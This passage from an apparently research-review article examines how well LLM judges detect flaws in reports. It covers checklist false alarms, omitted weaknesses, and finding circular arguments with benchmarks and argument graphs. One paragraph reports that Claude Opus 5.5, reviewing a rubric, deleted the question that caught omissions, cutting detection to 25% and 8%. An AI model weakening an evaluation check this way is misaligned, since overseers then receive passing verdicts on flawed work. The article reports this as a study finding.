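|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Judges using ten checks caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful answers than judges giving a free verdict, but they also failed nearly three-fifths of the faithful answers. The tradeoff was milder on a set of summaries, where judges using ten checks caught 8 points more of the unfaithful summaries and passed 14 points fewer of the faithful ones.

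Checks that each look reasonable are likely to reject many sound texts when combined. If each check wrongly fails 5% of sound texts, and the mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of sound texts pass all ten. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, so much of the harshness came from the rule that one failed check fails the answer.

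One of the checks that raised the most false alarms prohibited conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. It rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages requires some inference. Research reports exist largely to draw such inferences, so this check would be a bad way to find unsupported conclusions in them.

A test set made mostly of flawed texts can hide a judge's false alarms. One rubric tested by Asgari and colleagues caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% on a balanced set.

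*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) corrects for false alarms by subtracting a judge's false alarm rate on matched sound texts from its detection rate. For example, a judge that complained of a missing explanation in 86% of flawed reports and 60% of their sound versions would score 26 points.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most combinations of judge model and prompt also counted too many errors in reports where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more than six. The judges' counts therefore varied less than the experts' counts.

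False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the task's instructions. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, the share rose to 87%.

In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that telling the judge the requirements an answer had to meet cut false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer. But the whole gain in error detection came from showing the judge the source text.

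### When nobody has thought of the right question

Another experiment by Asgari and colleagues gives the best evidence that judges miss flaws because of their instructions rather than a lack of ability. An agent inspects an invented cloud computing system and reports its security weaknesses, and a judge compares the report with a full inventory of the system. When asked for a free-form verdict and not told to check for completeness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had left out an important weakness. When given six checks written by hand for each system, it caught all of these omissions and still passed 95.8% of correct reports.

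However, the person who wrote the checks knew which weaknesses each system contained. When the researchers added another weakness to each inventory without changing the checks, the judge caught none of the 12 reports that omitted it. Another rubric, which a model had revised after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail, caught all 12 and passed 83.3% of correct reports. The question that caught the omissions was broader than the rest and asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. When Claude Opus 5.5 later reviewed this rubric, it deleted that question from nearly every version as too vague, and detection fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

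The same broad question would be much harder to answer about a market analysis, because nobody has an inventory of everything one should contain. Judges also get some narrow questions wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges of deep research and programming tasks that overlooked explicit requirements in a rubric or imposed requirements it didn't contain. In one case, a judge accepted a table row because it gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion, even though other required fields were missing.

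A few questions can account for many of these mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that marked 10.4% of missing elements as present but only 0.1% of present elements as missing. Five of its 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. It is unclear whether those lines were badly worded or too hard for the judge. Rewording them and rerunning the judge would help settle this.

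## Whether evaluators can recognise circular arguments

Evaluators can check a report on any subject for claims that rest only on themselves, whereas some other flaws go unnoticed because nobody thought of the right question. It is less clear how well evaluators recognise circular arguments. Ben Avraham and colleagues planted them in their flawed reports, along with three other types of flaw, but published no separate result for them. Their Reasoning Quality metric scored the flawed reports about 40% lower, but it could have done so while missing every circular argument. The team also asked human raters whether the metric's checking plans were free of circular reasoning, but this tested the plans rather than the reports.

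*Time to REFLECT* and ReportLogic also test full reports without scoring circular arguments separately. Published detection rates for circular arguments seem to cover only much shorter texts.

### Three tests on shorter texts

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge the individual steps of maths solutions. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to contain one of eight kinds of flaw, including circular logic in 758 of them. Fourteen process reward models, trained to score single steps, and eleven general language models then marked each step as sound or faulty.

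For *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions and labelled them with 14 types of fallacy. Only seven posts beg the question. To get more examples of the rare types, they used logical rules and a language model to generate 20 sentences for each of 11 fallacies. Nine models then listed the fallacies they found in each sentence.

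*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could make a model abandon a correct answer. The model first had to answer a factual question correctly, then reject a false claim presented without an argument. It then received up to three rounds of argument for the false claim, built on one of ten fallacies. It passed if it never switched to the wrong answer.

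| Test | Task | Result for circular reasoning | Difficulty compared with other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Mark faulty steps | Average scores of 52.9 (process reward models), 50.1 (open language models) and 62.0 (proprietary ones); people scored 81.7 | Hardest or second hardest of 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, generated sentences | Name the fallacy | 96% on average | Second easiest of 11 |
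| Xu and colleagues, Reddit posts | Name the fallacy | 60% on average | Seventh easiest of 14 |
| Shen and colleagues | Keep a correct answer | 75–93%, depending on the model | Easiest or third easiest of 10 |

Circular reasoning is therefore among the hardest flaws to recognise in one test and among the easiest in another. The tests define circularity differently and measure different abilities. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, but their age doesn't explain the contrast.

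*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks, one of which is to choose among 13 fallacy labels. The main results include no separate figure for circular reasoning because they average that task with others, such as choosing between two warrants.

### Going in circles without arguing in a circle

In PRMBench, a solution is circular if it leaves a step and later returns to it. Where a direct solution would go from A to B, the circular one goes

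A → C → A → B.

Song and colleagues class this as a kind of redundancy. If the solution derived A properly the first time, B still has independent support, and the detour only wastes the reader's time. The price-cut report would likewise be repetitive but not circular if it described a real price test, inferred that demand is elastic, discussed what elasticity means and then repeated that demand is elastic.

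Later papers blur this difference. *R-PRM* (2025) describes the category as conclusions that return as premises, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes it as circular reasoning. A model that accepts a repeated, correct step has not misjudged the logic, so the low scores are not evidence that models overlook claims that support themselves, as these descriptions could suggest. VAIR's circular solutions, which lacked any real derivation, were closer to true circular arguments, and models caught most of them.

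The PRMBench scores also combine two abilities. Each is an average of two F1 scores, one for recognising faulty steps and one for recognising sound steps. For faulty steps,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of faulty steps the model flags, FP the number of sound steps it flags by mistake, and FN the number of faulty steps it misses. Random guessing scores about 50 on the benchmark as a whole. In the circular solutions, GPT-4o flagged 66.2% of the faulty steps but also 34.6% of the sound ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 27.4% of the faulty steps and 11.9% of the sound ones. Neither was close to reliable, and their errors were of opposite kinds.

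The human score of 81.7 is a rough guide at best, because it apparently reflects one person's work. Three volunteers divided up the nine categories (the eight flaws and a set of correct solutions) and judged 50 solutions in each. The models were also weak outside maths. When the team built similar tests in biology, chemistry and physics, process reward models averaged only 46 to 47 on circular logic.

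### Noticing, naming and penalising

A judge can notice that an argument is flawed without being able to name the fallacy, and it can notice or name the flaw without giving the text a lower score. Xu and colleagues measured noticing and naming separately.

The models noticed almost all the fallacies, but they also objected to many of the 502 sound sentences included as a control. Their F1 scores on the Reddit posts ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93. With equal numbers of fallacious and sound sentences and no misses, those scores correspond to false alarms on roughly 14% to 37% of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as fallacious. A judge that raises this many false alarms would probably object to the price-cut report, but it would object to many sound reports too.

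How well the models named the fallacy depended heavily on where the sentences came from. The generated sentences followed fixed logical patterns, which Xu and colleagues say made their fallacies more explicit. On the Reddit posts, each model named the fallacy in three to six of the seven examples. Seven posts are too few for a useful detection rate, but the gap between the two sources suggests that success on generated examples may not carry over to circular arguments in ordinary writing.

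A judge of research reports can identify a circular argument without calling it circular, for example by writing "The only evidence for elastic demand is the forecast that depends on it." A judge that writes "circular reasoning" because a report repeats its main finding has mistaken repetition for circularity.

The high resistance rates in *Truth or Sophistry?* may not show that models can recognise circular arguments. A trial ended early if the model accepted the false claim on its own, so the remaining trials tested models that had already rejected it. A circular argument mostly restates its claim, which gave these models little new reason to change their answer. The models also knew the right answer from the start, whereas a judge reading a sales forecast for next month can't know the answer and may accept an argument that it would reject on a question of settled fact.

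None of the three tests measured whether a circular argument lowers the score of a whole text. Other results from PRMBench suggest that judging a whole text may be a different ability from spotting faulty steps. Song and colleagues also used process reward models to pick the best of eight solutions to maths problems. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 at judging steps, compared with 65.5 for a Qwen model of similar size, but it picked a correct solution slightly more often (74.3% of the time compared with 73.4%). The models differed by less than three points at picking solutions, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a strong relationship between the two abilities, but it gives no reason to assume one.

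### Why circular arguments are a special case

Many checks look for false sentences, but a circular argument may contain none. If sales do rise 20% next month, both halves of the argument in the price-cut report will be true. Comparing the report with outside facts doesn't reveal the circularity, because it depends only on how the report connects its claims.

Circular reasoning can even raise a report's score. One of ReportLogic's criteria is whether premises and figures agree throughout a report. In the price-cut report they agree perfectly, because the elasticity and the forecast are the same estimate in two forms. If the writer had instead used two independent sources, with a price test suggesting a rise of 18% and last year's sales suggesting 21%, the argument would be much stronger. But the figures would no longer match, so a judge looking for consistency might prefer the circular version.

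A checker also has to see more of the argument to find a circle than to find most other structural faults. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compares several faults in argument diagrams. A checker can find a missing entry by looking at one item and a duplicate label by comparing two, but to find a circle it has to follow the connections from claim to claim until they lead back to the start.

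### Circles that span sections

Judging a report passage by passage makes most flaws easier to see, but it can hide a circular argument. Suppose a judge scores the price-cut report one section at a time. The early section infers from the sales forecast that demand is elastic. The inference is correct, and the judge may reasonably assume that a later section justifies the forecast. That later section bases the forecast on elastic demand, and the judge may assume that the earlier section has dealt with elasticity. Both sections can get full marks for reasoning, and no method of adding or averaging the marks will reveal the circle.

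A summary of the earlier sections could make the circular argument harder to detect. If it includes only the conclusion that demand is elastic, the later section will look better supported than it did without the summary. The summary would also have to include the reason for each conclusion. Overlapping passages would help only if one were long enough to contain both halves of the circular argument.

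A judge that reads the whole report at once has access to both sentences, but it still has to connect them among hundreds of others. The tests on shorter texts provide almost no evidence about whether it can. The circular solutions in PRMBench average about ten steps, and Xu and colleagues used single sentences or short posts.

### Searching a graph of claims

A more direct method is to turn the report into a graph and search it for circles. It has five steps:

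1. Extract each claim and record where it appears.
2. Link each claim to the reasons the report gives for it, noting which reasons work only in combination.
3. Merge claims that mean the same thing.
4. Search for groups of claims in which the arrows lead from each claim to all the others and back.
5. Check whether each group has support from outside.

The first step produces four claims from the two sentences in the price-cut report. The early section contains "demand for this line is elastic" and "the forecast has unit sales rising 20%". The later one contains "unit sales will rise 20%" and "demand is elastic". Linking the claims gives one arrow in each section, and the arrows form a circle only after the program merges the two statements about elasticity and the two about sales.

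The last step needs some care. The program first marks every claim that a reader can accept without further argument, such as a measurement or a statement from a reliable source. It then marks any claim for which the report gives at least one argument whose premises all have marks, and repeats this until nothing changes. If G₀ is the set of starting claims, each round produces

Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ ∪ {c : some argument for c has all its premises in Gₙ}.

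In the original price-cut report, neither claim in the circle ever gets a mark. If the report also describes a price test, the test has a mark from the start. Elastic demand then gets one in the first round and the forecast gets one in the second, even if the circle is still there. A mark means only that the report traces the claim back to some evidence, not that the evidence is good enough.

The word "all" in the rule matters when a circular argument includes a reliable citation. Suppose the report cites an economics textbook for the definition of elasticity. This adds an arrow into the circle from a reliable source, so a program that accepted any citation as outside support would clear the argument. But the definition must be combined with the forecast to support the claim that demand is elastic, and the forecast has no mark, so the circle still lacks support.

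The search also has to follow the direction of the arrows. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) rules out circles of support but allows loops that appear only when the direction is ignored. For example, if a price test shows that more visitors bought something and that each buyer bought more, both results can support the forecast. The four claims form a ring when drawn as a diagram, but the argument isn't circular because no arrow leads from the forecast back to the test.

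### How merging goes wrong

Suppose the repaired report contains the sentences "Sales rose 20% in the test" and "Sales will rise 20% next month". One is an observation and the other a prediction, but a program could easily take them for the same claim. The wrong merge turns a sound argument into a circle:

```
  Correct graph

  Sales rose 20% in the test ──► Demand is elastic ──► Sales will rise 20%

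  After the wrong merge

  Sales up 20%  ───────►  Demand is elastic
       ▲                          │
       └──────────────────────────┘
```

The merge also removes the observation as a separate claim, so the check for outside support may fail too. The program would then flag the report as having no evidence, even though the report contains the evidence it needs.

A missed merge hides a real circle, as happens if a program doesn't recognise "shoppers respond strongly to price" as another way of saying "demand is elastic":

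```
  Shoppers respond strongly ──► Sales will rise 20% ──► Demand is elastic
```

The program might still flag the first claim as unsupported, but most reports contain many unsupported premises, and a reader could easily accept this one as common knowledge.

Even a low error rate can create false circles. A 200-claim report contains 19,900 pairs of claims, so a program that wrongly merges one pair in a thousand will make about 20 wrong merges. Most would be harmless, because merging two claims creates a false circle only if arrows already lead from one to the other. But a conclusion often resembles its evidence, as in the example, so the pairs that would create false circles are also some of the easiest to confuse.

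To find a circle of two claims, each worded differently in two places, the program has to get two links and two merges right. If it gets each right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will find about 66% of these circles (0.9⁴). For circles of three claims, which need three links and three merges, it will find about 53% (0.9⁶). A program that merges claims more readily will miss fewer real circles but create more false ones.

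*GroundWork* (2026), a system for analysing arguments across a collection of documents, can keep two claims separate in its graph and link them to show that they report the same finding. A search for circular arguments could use these links provisionally, and a person could then check the ones on which a suspected circle depends.

### Systems that build or check argument graphs

Bąba and Chudziak measured how well a model performs the search step. They took 112 short texts for which people had drawn argument graphs, and added a circle of support to 70 of the graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 97% of the circles. It also objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. A simple program that follows the arrows finds every circle in such a graph without false alarms, and takes about a millisecond, compared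 with nearly three seconds for the model.

The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier research in which models got worse at such tasks as graphs grew. A graph of a long report could have hundreds of nodes. An ordinary program can easily search a graph that size, so there is little reason to use a language model for that step. The 97% figure also applies only when the graph is correct, so it doesn't measure how often models detect circular arguments in prose.

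Some of the model's false alarms point to a problem that could also affect extraction. The model objected more often to graphs that contained exceptions, and sometimes treated an exception that blocks an argument as a reason in its favour. For example, the price-cut report might include the warning "if sales rise by less than 10% next month, demand isn't elastic after all". Such a small rise would count against the claim that demand is elastic, but an extractor that mistook the warning for a reason to believe the claim would draw an arrow from next month's sales to elastic demand and create a false circle.

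*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers most of the earlier steps. A language model extracts claims, merges paraphrases, identifies the main conclusion and traces its premises one level at a time. The team found that the system recovered the structure of arguments adequately in tests on textbook arguments and existing datasets. But it would hide a circular argument, because its designers require graphs without circles. They reason that a premise needs justification independent of its conclusion.

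To keep circles out of its graph, the system never considers a claim it has already visited as a possible premise. In the price-cut report, it would start from the forecast and find elastic demand as the reason. It could not then list the forecast as the reason for elastic demand, so the finished graph would show elastic demand as an ordinary premise. If a circle appears later, when the system attaches leftover claims, it merges the claims in the circle into a single unit. A version that recorded the forbidden links instead of discarding them could be useful for detecting circular arguments.

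The system can also add premises that a text leaves unstated. This helps to reconstruct an ordinary argument, but in a circular one it could supply the missing evidence. If the model added "past discounts have raised sales sharply" as a reason for elastic demand, the argument would seem to have outside support that the report never gave. *GroundWork* records which parts of an argument came from the documents and which were added later, so a checker using such records could ignore the additions.

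There seems to be no published error rate for the whole procedure on research reports. Until there is one, it is safer to use a graph to find suspected circles than to decide whether an argument is circular. For each suspected circle, a program could show a judge the relevant sentences side by side and ask whether the report gives any other reason to believe them. Bąba and Chudziak propose a similar division of labour, in which exact programs check a graph's structure, language models check whether it matches the text, and people decide the remaining cases.
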